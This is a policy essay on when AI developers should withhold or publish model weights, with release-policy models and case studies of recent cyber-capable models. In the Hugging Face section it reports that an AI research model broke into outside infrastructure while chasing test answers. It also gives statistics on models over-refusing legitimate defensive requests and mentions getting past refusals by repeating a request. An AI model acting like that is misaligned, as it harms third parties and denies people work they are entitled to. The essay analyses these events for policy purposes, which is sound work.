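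Toner does not claim that using the buffer well will be enough. AI could advance so fast that several threats arrive together, or a new technique could suddenly improve the hacking abilities of models that are already public. She is also less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have much less experience with that kind of problem.

### When developers speed up replication themselves

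The developer can also influence s, which so far has been treated as a fact about competitors. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022), a study of how models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 spread, gives a best guess that knowing about GPT-3 sped up similar work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 1 to 18 months. Cottier could not separate the effects of the published paper, the excitement that followed and any inside knowledge. OpenAI had not published GPT-3's weights, so withholding weights does not prevent this effect, perhaps because competitors only need to know that an approach works.

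Technical details can speed them up further. Cottier uses the term "diffusion cascade" to describe how partial publications help others reproduce a closed model. For example, NVIDIA published its Megatron-LM training code in 2019, and at least four organisations later used it to build models similar to GPT-3. Publishing weights gives other developers more, because they can then fine-tune the model itself and distil it without a provider's limits. How much time this saves them is less clear, since a developer that already has a comparable model may gain little.

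If announcing a model shortens the average time to replication from six months to four, the chance that the developer's testers finish first falls from 0.50 to 0.40 under the race formula. The developer could avoid this by keeping the model secret, but defenders cannot prepare for a capability they don't know about. It could partly solve this problem by announcing what the model can do but not how it was trained.

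Expecting replication can also help cause it. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Cottier quotes from an earlier study, recalled the strain of holding back the GPT-3 paper for months while others might publish first. Suppose two developers have equivalent models and each has a one-in-ten chance of learning the truth by waiting. Each should publish now if it thinks the other has more than about a 41% chance of publishing during the wait. If both put that chance at 50%, both publish, and each takes the other's release as proof that it was right. If both put it at 20%, waiting is worth 21.1, so neither publishes.

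Better tests make this outcome less likely. If the tests are certain to reveal the truth, a developer should publish early only when it thinks the chance of being overtaken is above about 94%.

Commercial rewards make immediate release more likely. If a developer has k = 0.5 and r = 0.5, its waiting is worth 29.75 to society. Suppose being first would bring the company a private gain of more than 19.5, which it would lose if a competitor published during the wait. The company would then do better to release immediately, even if it also gave full weight to society's interests. Most of that gain comes at its competitors' expense, so society has no matching reason to hurry.

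Competition can also lead firms to wait. In one equilibrium of Weeds's model of research races, both firms wait longer than a single firm would, because each knows that starting its project would prompt the other to start. Two AI developers could delay releasing their model weights for the same reason if each believed that its own release would prompt the other's.

A developer should therefore estimate r as the chance that someone else publishes while it waits, excluding releases that would happen only in response to the developer's own. A competitor that has finished an equivalent model but would publish only to avoid falling behind adds little to r. If a competitor has already announced a release date, the estimate should include the full probability that it publishes during the wait.

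## Identifying who is delayed

The calculations so far used a single date for replication, the day somebody else publishes an equivalent model. In practice, people get a substitute at different times, so withholding delays some of them much longer than others. The value of withholding therefore depends on what each of them would have done with the model.

### Three groups and four policies

Commey compares release policies by their effects on three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute when a developer withholds a model. Opportunistic misusers have little money or skill and mostly use what is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many separate maintainers, companies and public bodies that protect their own systems.

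The developer can choose among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** the developer keeps the weights and offers hosted or otherwise restricted use.
- **Defender-first window:** selected defenders get the model early, and public release follows on a set date.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes at once, with defaults such as trained refusals.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes at once with almost no safeguards.

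Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a constant hazard rate λ_S and defenders at a rate λ_D. Each rate covers every route, from theft to a competitor's release. Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 and 0.70 a year, so adversaries take about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43. A group that values the capability more, or can pursue it more cheaply, makes more effort and so has a higher rate.

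A policy's value to society, W, is

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b − H(t)] dt − I.

Here b is the yearly benefit of access, including privacy and competition, and H is the yearly harm. The discount rate ρ reduces the weight of later years, and I is the one-time loss that arises because nobody can recall the copies. Controlled access can also cause a one-time loss, for instance if someone breaks into the provider.

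Harm depends on the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and it grows disproportionately as the gap widens. Opportunistic misuse is a separate source of harm. Defenders reduce harm more when many of them take part, because they know different programs, languages and local conditions.

### What release adds for each group

Suppose a group finds a substitute at time T and keeps it. Its discounted access time from then on is e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all the possible dates gives

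A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

Under controlled access, a group's discounted access time rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. Adversaries therefore get more discounted access time than defenders if and only if they find substitutes faster. With Commey's baseline rates and a discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 discounted years and defenders get 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups 2.86, which is a larger gain for defenders.

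A developer may care more about a particular date, such as a year from now. The probability that a group still has no substitute at time t is e^(−λt). If the model would add q to the group's capability, releasing it adds an expected

q × e^(−λt).

In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, and the model is equally useful to both (q = 1). After one year, release adds e^(−0.2) = 0.819 to the adversaries' expected capability and e^(−1.5) = 0.223 to the defenders'. Adversaries gain about 3.7 times as much because most defenders would have found a substitute without the release. The argument that withholding hurts defenders most therefore fails if defenders have the better alternatives.

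It can also fail when adversaries have better alternatives. Suppose the adversaries' rate is 2 and the defenders' is 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. Release then adds more to the adversaries (0.677) than to the defenders (0.607).

Opportunistic misusers have a rate close to zero, so release gives them almost the full q whenever it happens. To judge a release, a reviewer would multiply each group's gain by the harm or protection it produces per unit of capability. The protection from defenders then has to outweigh the harm from both kinds of attacker plus the loss from irreversibility.

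### The rate at which release becomes better

Commey also studies a simpler case in which harm rises in direct proportion to the adversaries' capability. Let D be the value of immediate release minus the value of controlled access. Then

D(λ_S) = D(0) + (αq_S/ρ) × λ_S/(λ_S + ρ),

where α is the yearly harm per unit of adversary capability and q_S is the capability that the model adds. D(0) is the difference if adversaries would never find a substitute. The second term is the harm they would do with substitutes under controlled access. The faster they find one, the less harm the developer prevents by withholding.

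If release is worse when adversaries never find a substitute and better when they find one at once, there is exactly one rate at which the two policies are equally good:

λ_S* = ρθ/(1 − θ), with θ = −ρD(0)/(αq_S).

For example, let ρ be 0.35 and αq_S be 1.1, so that adversaries could do at most 1.1/0.35 = 3.14 of discounted harm. Suppose release would be worse than controlled access by 2 if adversaries never found a substitute. Then θ is 0.64 and λ_S* is 0.61 a year, so release is better only if adversaries would take less than about 20 months on average to find a substitute.

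There may be no such threshold. If release starts out worse by more than 3.14, as it could if opportunistic misuse were severe, controlled access is better even against adversaries who already have a substitute. If release benefits everyone else enough, release is better even when adversaries would never find a substitute.

### The simulation

The full calculation compares all four policies and assumes that a wide capability gap does disproportionate damage. With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores best, at −1.07. Immediate safeguarded release scores −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and minimally restricted release −1.96. The units are arbitrary, so only the order and the differences matter. Commey capped the window at two years and warns against treating 1.72 as a recommendation.

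To test other assumptions, Commey varied thirteen inputs together and found the best policy at 2,048 points spread across their ranges. Safeguarded open weights were best at 43.6% of the points and the defender-first window at 31.3%. Controlled access won at 18.3%, and only 6.8% of the points favoured minimally restricted weights. At 118 of the 642 points where the defender-first window was best, its lead was very narrow (below 0.01).

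Commey chose the ranges to illustrate how the policies compare and did not estimate them from data, so a share of 43.6% is not the probability that a real developer would be right to publish.

The results depend heavily on the ranges. When Commey narrowed them, controlled access won at only 7.7% of the points and minimally restricted weights at 0.5%. With wider ranges, controlled access won at 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%, and minimally restricted weights won at 10.6%. All three versions assume that wider access never reduces the benefits b. Commey considers this the most consequential structural assumption, and anyone who doubts it would need a different calculation.

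The simulation is more useful for showing which inputs matter. The table gives the share of points at which controlled access wins in the lowest and highest quarters of an input's range.

| Input | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic misuse | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| One-time losses under controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
| Speed at which adversaries find substitutes | 25.3% | 12.9% |

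The replication objection is mostly about the last row, yet opportunistic misuse makes the largest difference.

### Why opportunistic misusers carry much of the case

Withholding weights may delay a state agency by a few months. It can delay an opportunistic misuser until somebody publishes a model that is just as easy to get. Opportunistic misusers may also far outnumber state agencies, so the total damage can be large even if each does little.

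In Commey's formulas, the choice between immediate safeguarded release and controlled access depends heavily on how much harm opportunistic misuse does. With the baseline inputs, release is better if sophisticated adversaries need less than about three years on average to find a substitute. If opportunistic misuse is twice as harmful, that threshold falls to about four and a half months. If there is no opportunistic misuse, release is better unless those adversaries would need centuries.

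Safeguards can deter opportunistic misusers even though a skilled attacker can remove them. The baseline assumes safeguards prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13% less effective for defenders. If they prevented less than about 42% of this misuse, immediate release would be worse than controlled access.

Recent open models give some reason to doubt that their safeguards are this effective. AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations in government tests. A casual user might give up sooner than the professional evaluators who ran these tests, but safeguards don't deter anyone when the model helps without objecting.

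Moonshot tried a different safeguard for its next model. It cut hacking data before it published the weights, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model might have been more dangerous otherwise, but AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it still matched a leading closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

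Low prices also matter more to someone with little money than to a state agency. In AISI's July tests, the two models in each comparison below solved the same short hacking tasks every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.28 |

At these prices, $1,000 pays for 80 tasks with Opus 4.5 and about 3,570 with V4 Pro. On the 32-step network attack, a full run with V4 Pro cost an estimated $1.19, compared with about $85 for either Opus model. But V4 Pro made less progress than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker closed model released seven months earlier.

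These are advertised prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed. The per-task comparison also excludes any task that either model sometimes failed. Commey adds that the figures cover only model use, and an attacker also needs skilled labour and a way into the target. Lower prices also help volunteer defenders, who still have to check and distribute every fix.

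There is little direct evidence of how much harm opportunistic misusers do with open models. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his earlier view that publishing a model like Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he had seen little public evidence that much had changed. He became less confident in October, when a wave of critical security flaws came to light.

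Neither observation is conclusive, because victims may not know which model an attacker used, and defenders with AI tools also find and disclose flaws. Even a working exploit is only one step towards harm. As Lambert notes, an attacker with the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built using GLM-5.3 would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it.

### The Hugging Face incident

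In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its security team tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading models through commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and malicious code.

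The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that usually takes days. The attacker's data and the credentials mentioned in it never left the company. For this task, hosted access was not an adequate substitute for weights the defenders could run themselves.

The incident quickly became part of the policy debate. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the safeguards had "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that open models let his team work without asking permission. His company's business depends on open models, and he has long opposed restrictions on them.

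GLM-5.2 was already public when the attack happened. The incident shows that defenders can benefit from a capable open model, but not that a stronger one would have helped them more. A developer deciding whether to publish a new model has to ask how much more it would help with this kind of work than GLM-5.2 does.

Safeguards were also the immediate obstacle, and a provider can lift them for people it trusts. OpenAI (2026) later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but it advised other defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an incident. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the attack, gives the same advice on the website of SANS, a security training organisation. He argues that a procedure for requesting exceptions does not replace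 a model the team has already tested.

Hugging Face is not a typical defender. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* argues that most organisations lack the expertise to switch models during a crisis. Cisco sells security products, but the point is plausible and weakens the case that publishing weights is enough to help distributed defenders. Commey notes that nobody ran a matched comparison, so GLM-5.2's contribution to the result is unknown. Hugging Face did not name the providers or report how often they refused.

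OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models, running with reduced refusals, had carried out the attack while looking for the answers to a hacking test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that OpenAI had never offered to anyone outside the company. The case is therefore weak evidence about misuse of open models, but it shows that a model can harm outsiders while its developer is withholding it. A reviewer should count that danger as a risk of controlled access.

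Refusals affect other defenders too. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a contest in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, including 43.8% of those for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of those to analyse malicious software.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised and 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers removed the claim from the first set, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The claim may have increased refusals because attackers often make it too.

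The refusal rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3. All three models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different. The study also counted vague answers as refusals and did not measure how much time the defenders lost.

### Why a developer's interests differ from society's

Commey assumes that a private developer maximises its profit minus a share of the harm. In the baseline, discounted harm is almost the same under controlled access (1.69) as under immediate safeguarded release (1.70), so the developer will choose mainly by profit, whatever share of the harm it bears. Immediate release is better for society by 0.35, because the wider benefits outweigh the one-time cost of irreversibility.

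A developer that sells hosted access has reasons to withhold too much. It earns subscription fees, collects data on how people use the model and makes customers more dependent on its service, even if withholding protects nobody. It also does not bear the losses from attacks that defenders could have prevented if they had the weights.

Other developers have reasons to publish too much. A free model can undercut a competitor's paid product, attract people who build compatible tools, or set a technical standard. Commey notes that Meta acknowledged it would benefit from wide adoption of its Llama models. If criminals misuse the weights, their victims bear most of the loss, especially where liability law is weak.

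A developer's choice to release or withhold model weights is poor evidence of what is best for society. A company that cites safety when it withholds a model may also be protecting its revenue, and one that cites wider access when it releases a model may be trying to weaken a rival. A reviewer should estimate the developer's profits separately from the effects on everyone else.

### What a reviewer would have to measure

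Commey lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured. Some are easier to estimate than others.

1. **How long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute.** The replication lag gives a rough upper limit, because they can use a public model like anyone else. Theft, distillation or private development may be faster.
2. **How long defenders need, and what it costs them.** This includes the time to get hardware, permission and staff. A reviewer could ask a sample of hospitals, small companies and volunteer maintainers.
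3. **How long defenders take to turn access into protection.** The clock should stop when users have installed a working fix, not when a model has suggested one. An average can hide a few important systems that take years.
4. **How many attackers would depend on easy public access, and how much harm they would do.** Incident records from before and after a major release could help, if investigators note which model the attacker used. This is probably the hardest quantity to estimate, and it has a large effect on the result.
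5. **How much protection wider participation adds.** A thousand more users help little if they all check the same program. The reviewer also needs to compare the cost of turning the model's abilities into an attack with the cost of turning them into a defence.
6. **How often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work.** The reviewer should also record how long it takes to get an exception and whether sensitive data has to leave the defender's systems. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes rating each type of request by its risk, its defensive benefit and how often legitimate users are likely to make it. Such ratings would help separate costly refusals from useful ones.

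## Planning a delay that can change the decision

Measuring the quantities on Commey's list takes time. Withholding a model in the meantime makes users wait, and it has option value only if something people learn or do could change the release decision or the harm a release would cause. A test might lead the developer to keep the weights private or publish a changed version. Defenders might fix enough flaws that the same release would do less harm.

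The best sign that a delay could change the decision is that the developer said beforehand which result would stop the release. Published findings that nobody had when the delay began are also good evidence. An announcement that an evaluation took place doesn't show that its results could have affected the release.

A delay can be worthwhile even if the release then goes ahead as planned. In the worked example, the model is safe with probability 0.8, so even perfect tests would lead to release four times out of five. If four developers each ran such tests, the chance of all four releasing would be 41% (0.8⁴).

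### Five delays compared

| Model | Length of the delay | Stated purpose | Documented work | What changed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 264 days to the largest weights, in 2019 | Limit misuse and study it | Studies of misuse, a detector | Nothing; OpenAI followed its schedule |
| gpt-oss | 25 days after the second postponement, in 2025 | More safety tests | Worst-case fine-tuning | Nothing visible |
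| Kimi K3 | 11 days, in July 2026 | No safety purpose given | Government hacking tests, software support | Nothing; Moonshot had fixed the date |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 days, in August 2026 | Evaluate and strengthen safety | No published findings | A more restrictive licence |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Since April 2026 | A head start for defenders | More than 10,000 flaws found | Weights still private, more defenders admitted |

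OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

Some of the research in those months could have changed the plan. A team at Cornell University asked readers how credible they found text from the different versions, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on alone. It also reported no strong evidence of misuse of the versions already public, but this was weaker support for the final release because people may ignore a small model and still misuse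 a better one.

In August 2019, two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2 model. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since the summer, but wrote that it had kept to its schedule to provide a test case of staged release. So for its last two and a half months, the delay could do little to prevent misuse and was mainly useful as practice in staged release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the GPT-2 decision as the start of OpenAI's retreat from fully open releases.

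OpenAI's next open-weight language model was gpt-oss, almost six years later. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that the company postponed the release twice within four weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the second postponement on 11 July 2025. He said that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were released, and he gave no new date.

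OpenAI's researchers tested how dangerous the model could become after an attacker altered it, which is the right question for an open-weight release. To simulate an attack, they fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as good as they could make it at biological and hacking tasks, and let it browse the web for the biological ones. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that had not reached the company's "High" danger threshold. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

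OpenAI had set that threshold before it ran the tests, so a bad result could have stopped the release. This makes gpt-oss the clearest case of a release decision that depended on evidence, even though the outcome did not change. How much the postponement contributed is less certain, because some of the tests may have begun before July.

By contrast, when Moonshot launched hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it had already promised the weights for 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Kimi's countdown page on Hugging Face gave the date and the model's features but no safety reason for the eleven-day wait. On release day, Kimi said it favours open weights because of wider access, privacy and users' control over their data, but these reasons don't explain the wait.

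The interval still gave chip makers and hosting companies, including Huawei and Alibaba, time to get their systems ready for the first day. UK AISI and CAISI also tested the model's hacking skills before the weights were public, which shows that outside evaluators can produce a useful result in less than two weeks. But Moonshot had not made the release conditional on the results of these tests. UK AISI had scheduled its standard tests of Kimi K3 for after the weights came out, when the results could no longer affect the decision.

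### What two weeks could do for GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios reported that Z.ai planned to use the time to test the model with selected security partners and strengthen its safeguards. The company also acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

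Paying customers could use GLM-5.3 at launch through options that included subscriptions from $18 a month and an API, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay therefore only stopped people from running and altering the model privately. This kept the loss to users small and could have let Z.ai watch for misuse before deciding whether to release the weights.

There is little public evidence that Z.ai learned anything relevant to the decision. When it released the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, it said that it had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives no results, and Z.ai never announced which result would have led it to keep the weights private. It may have found and fixed problems without publishing them, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

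The previous model, GLM-5.2, had a standard licence with almost no restrictions, but the GLM-5.3 licence requires a company with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a safety review before it sells access to the model. Z.ai had not announced the licence at launch, so the review requirement may have resulted from the delay. The requirement affects a few very large hosting companies and does not hinder a criminal with a private copy.

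Two weeks was also far too short for defenders to fix the flaws found with GLM-5.3. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai, working with two universities and several Chinese security firms, had used the model to find 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Around the launch, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo, which means keeping a flaw secret while the software's maker works on a fix (news.baeke.info, 2026). These counts date from the start of the delay, so the delay did not produce them.

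After someone finds a software flaw, the software's maker has to confirm the report, write a fix, check that it does not break anything else and release it, and then users have to install it. In *a year to fix security*, the developer jyn argues that AI can now speed up finding and fixing flaws, and that the remaining difficulty is deploying the fixes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the organisation normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships a fix, to protect people who are slow to update.

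Suppose a fix takes two months on average to reach the people who need it, with a constant hazard rate. The chance that a given flaw is closed within 14 days is then 1 − e^(−14/60), or about 21%. Defenders would have closed about 500 of the 2,383 flaws under embargo before anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for the rest. The number could be higher, since software makers may have fixed some flaws before the delay began.

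Attackers may not have to find the flaws themselves, because a published fix can reveal what was wrong, as Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3 on Firefox showed. Ament, Edelman and Barry report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026) that similar attempts against Chrome failed. Both browsers now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues think that may still be too slow. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

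A developer planning a delay should therefore count a flaw as fixed only when users have installed the update. Based on tests of its own models, Anthropic similarly warns that people who have not yet installed a published fix face a much larger threat than before.

Z.ai had promised an evaluation, not that anyone would finish repairs. Two weeks was a reasonable length for an evaluation, but no result was published. Z.ai also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for flaws, but maintainers can use that service just as well after the release.

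### Anthropic's head start for defenders

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic says it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give trusted defenders a head start before malicious users had similar models. These defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Anthropic considers the head start over, because GLM-5.3 has comparable abilities and anyone can download it.

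The best evidence that the time was useful comes from Firefox. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla attributes this roughly fourteenfold increase in the monthly rate partly to more capable models and partly to better techniques for using them.

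Those repairs are still useful now that an equivalent model is public, because the flaws stay fixed. The length of the head start also mattered. If fixes take two months on average to reach users, a flaw reported in early April had about a 90% chance of being closed by the end of August, compared with 21% for one reported at the start of Z.ai's two weeks. Defenders had less time to fix flaws they found later, and we can't tell from a total of 10,000 flaws found how many they fixed. Mozilla also has far more engineers than a typical open-source project.

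Anthropic never promised to publish Mythos Preview's weights, so strictly speaking it restricted access and did not delay a release. It limited who could use the hosted model. The work done in those months could not change a decision about publishing the weights, because Anthropic had no plan to make one. The case is good evidence that a few months of preparation can reduce harm, but it offers little evidence about how a developer learns whether to publish. Anthropic also earns money from keeping its models closed, as jyn points out while agreeing with the company's warning.

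### Choosing the most open option the evidence supports

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) recommends widening access in steps, choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each one and letting each release inform the next. The evidence has to include tests of which harmful tasks the model can complete, even after someone removes its safeguards, and the developer's assessment of whether defenders are ready for it.

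The company acknowledges that defenders can prepare only if they have capable models to work with, but that each expansion of access also adds people who might misuse them. It suggests intermediate steps such as monitored hosted access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting of defenders. These steps have to follow each other quickly, or defenders will learn from a model that is already out of date.

Thinking Machines Lab had already published the weights of its first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, when it set out the rule in July 2026. The company tested both models itself, had four outside organisations test Inkling before release, and ran a fine-tuning study to see how dangerous the models could become. FAR.AI, for example, examined weapons and hacking, while Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Neither model was at the frontier, so the main question was whether they added to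 the risk from open models that people could already download. The company also considered whether customising Inkling, or using it with images and sound, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that a material increase in risk was unlikely.

This decision was easier than the ones Z.ai and Anthropic faced, because a developer whose model is behind existing open models has little to gain from waiting. The rule has not yet been tested on a hard case, in which a model is ahead of every public one and the evidence is mixed.

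In such a case the result depends on what "supports" means. In the worked example, releasing now has an expected value of 20, which could count as support. Hosted access with tests that have an even chance of revealing the truth is worth 47.5, so a developer who chose the most open option with a positive expected value would give up more than half of the expected value available. The rule works better if the evidence has to show that the next step is worth more than staying at the current one and learning more.

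The steps also differ in how easily the developer can reverse them. If hosted fine-tuning turns out to be dangerous, the developer can end it the same day, so modest evidence is enough to try it. Publishing the weights should require much more evidence. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety and on the setting, which could accommodate this higher standard.

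### Why a delay needs a deadline

People who find security flaws must also decide how long to keep them secret. If they publish a flaw immediately, attackers can use it before there is a fix. But if the software's maker can choose how long the flaw stays secret, it may be slow to fix it, and an attacker may find the flaw independently. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled how long the secrecy should last.

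In their model, a public body chooses when to disclose the flaw, and the software's maker then decides when to release a fix. A faster fix is more expensive for the maker, but a slower one leaves users exposed for longer. Because the maker bears only part of the users' losses, it usually takes longer than is best for society. The public body can speed up the fix by setting an earlier disclosure date, because attacks increase once the flaw is public.

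A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that producing a fix by day t costs the maker 900/t. Users lose 1 for each day the flaw is unfixed and secret, and 10 for each day it is unfixed and public. The maker bears a quarter of their losses. If nobody ever discloses the flaw, the maker minimises 900/t + t/4 and releases the fix on day 60. Counting all of the users' losses, the best release date is day 30, which minimises 900/t + t.

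| Date of disclosure | Day the fix is ready | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60 | 75 |
| Day 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Day 10 | 19 | 147 |

A disclosure deadline that is too early can be worse than none. If the flaw is disclosed on day 30, the maker finishes its fix that day. Taking another day would save it about 1 in production costs but add 2.5 to its share of users' losses. If the flaw is disclosed on day 10, the maker hurries but still needs until day 19, and users spend nine days exposed to attackers who know about the flaw.

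Arora, Telang and Xu also found that giving the maker longer does not always lead to a better fix. If some users can protect themselves without a fix, for example by switching off the affected feature, the public body should disclose sooner. This can still leave society worse off, because earlier disclosure endangers everyone without a workaround.

An announced date for releasing model weights can put similar pressure on software makers. If the developer sets no date, software makers have less reason to put the work ahead of other tasks. The arrival of a substitute is also a deadline, but nobody can know the date in advance or extend it.

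The comparison is limited because the disclosure model concerns one flaw and one maker, whereas a powerful AI model can expose flaws in hundreds of products. A date that suits a browser with weekly updates may come years too early for hospital equipment. Once users have installed a fix, disclosing the old flaw does little harm, but a published AI model can still be used to find new ones. A developer should therefore set a firm date for deciding whether to publish, without promising to publish on that date.

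### A worked release memo

The developer in the earlier example had a model that achieved arbitrary code execution on 30 of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, and expected an equivalent open model in 4 to 14 months. The following memo applies the test to that developer, using invented dates and thresholds.

On 7 December 2026, the developer decides to withhold the weights until a review on 7 April 2027. Approved security teams get hosted access immediately. The review comes after four months because an equivalent model could appear any time from then on.

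**Questions.** The developer lists only questions whose answers could change what it does:

1. How much does the model help people with little hacking experience? Testers remove its refusals and give it to 30 volunteers, who try to break into a practice network. Another 30 use the best open model. If both groups do about equally well, this is a reason to publish. If the first group succeeds at least twice as often, the developer keeps withholding.
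2. Can retraining remove the exploit skills for good? If outsiders cannot restore them by fine-tuning, and the model still does ordinary programming well, the developer can publish the retrained version.
3. Are defenders installing fixes? The aim is for 90% of the systems in the programme to have installed fixes for the serious flaws found by the end of January. A much lower figure means that a release in April would do more harm.
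4. Which legitimate users does hosted access fail? If hospitals or researchers cannot use it, the developer tries to serve them with supervised copies on secure machines and counts any remaining loss as a drawback of waiting.

**Milestones.** Each one ends with a result that the developer writes down before it looks at the next:

| Date | Work due | What the result could change |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Rerun the tests on the best open models, after fine-tuning them | If one already matches, bring the review forward |
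| 22 February | Finish the trial with volunteers | Publish, or keep withholding |
| 22 March | Outsiders try to restore the exploit skills of the retrained version | Publish that version |
| 7 April | Count installed fixes and hold the review | Publish, publish the retrained version, or withhold until a new date |

With the figures from the worked example, including the 49% chance of learning the truth within four months, waiting is worth about 44, compared with 20 for releasing now. The discount factor for the shorter delay is about 0.9. The gain from waiting is larger if defenders also install fixes in the meantime.

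If nobody holds the review, the weights stay private, because a missed meeting should not trigger an irreversible release. But on 21 April an outside reviewer, who has had access to the results throughout, publishes the memo and whatever the tests have found. This gives the developer a reason to decide on time without forcing it to release the weights.

### Events that reopen the decision

The developer should revisit the decision before April if one of the facts behind the memo changes. The most important such change is the arrival of a new substitute. When someone publishes a strong open model, the developer reruns its tests on that model within a week or so. If the open model fully matches the withheld one, most of the reason for withholding is gone, as happened when the two Brown University researchers published their copy of GPT-2 in August 2019. If it matches only in part, the developer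 estimates again how much harm withholding still prevents.

A fall in the cost of running a model can weaken or strengthen the case for withholding weights. If a comparable open model becomes much cheaper to run, people with little money can already get similar capabilities, so withholding achieves less. If new software lets the developer's own model run on a single cheap machine, a release would reach many more opportunistic misusers, which strengthens the case for withholding.

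If a patch programme fails, the unfixed systems make a release more dangerous, but the delay is also failing to provide the protection it was meant to provide. Extending it without changing anything else would repeat the failure. The developer should find out what is holding up the fixes, for instance a shortage of maintainers, and extend the delay only if it can do something about that.

Theft of the weights would also reopen the decision, because the thieves would have the model while most defenders did not. A serious attack through hosted access would reopen it too, because it would be direct evidence of the harm the model can do.

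### Signs that a delay has become indefinite

Extensions are easy to justify one at a time. In the worked example, if the developer has learned nothing from the tests by April, waiting another four months is worthwhile as long as there is at least about a 4% chance of learning the truth in time. Almost any testing team could claim a chance that high. But if the developer waits a year and learns nothing, the value of a release falls from 20 to about 14.5, and defenders without access may suffer losses not included in this figure.

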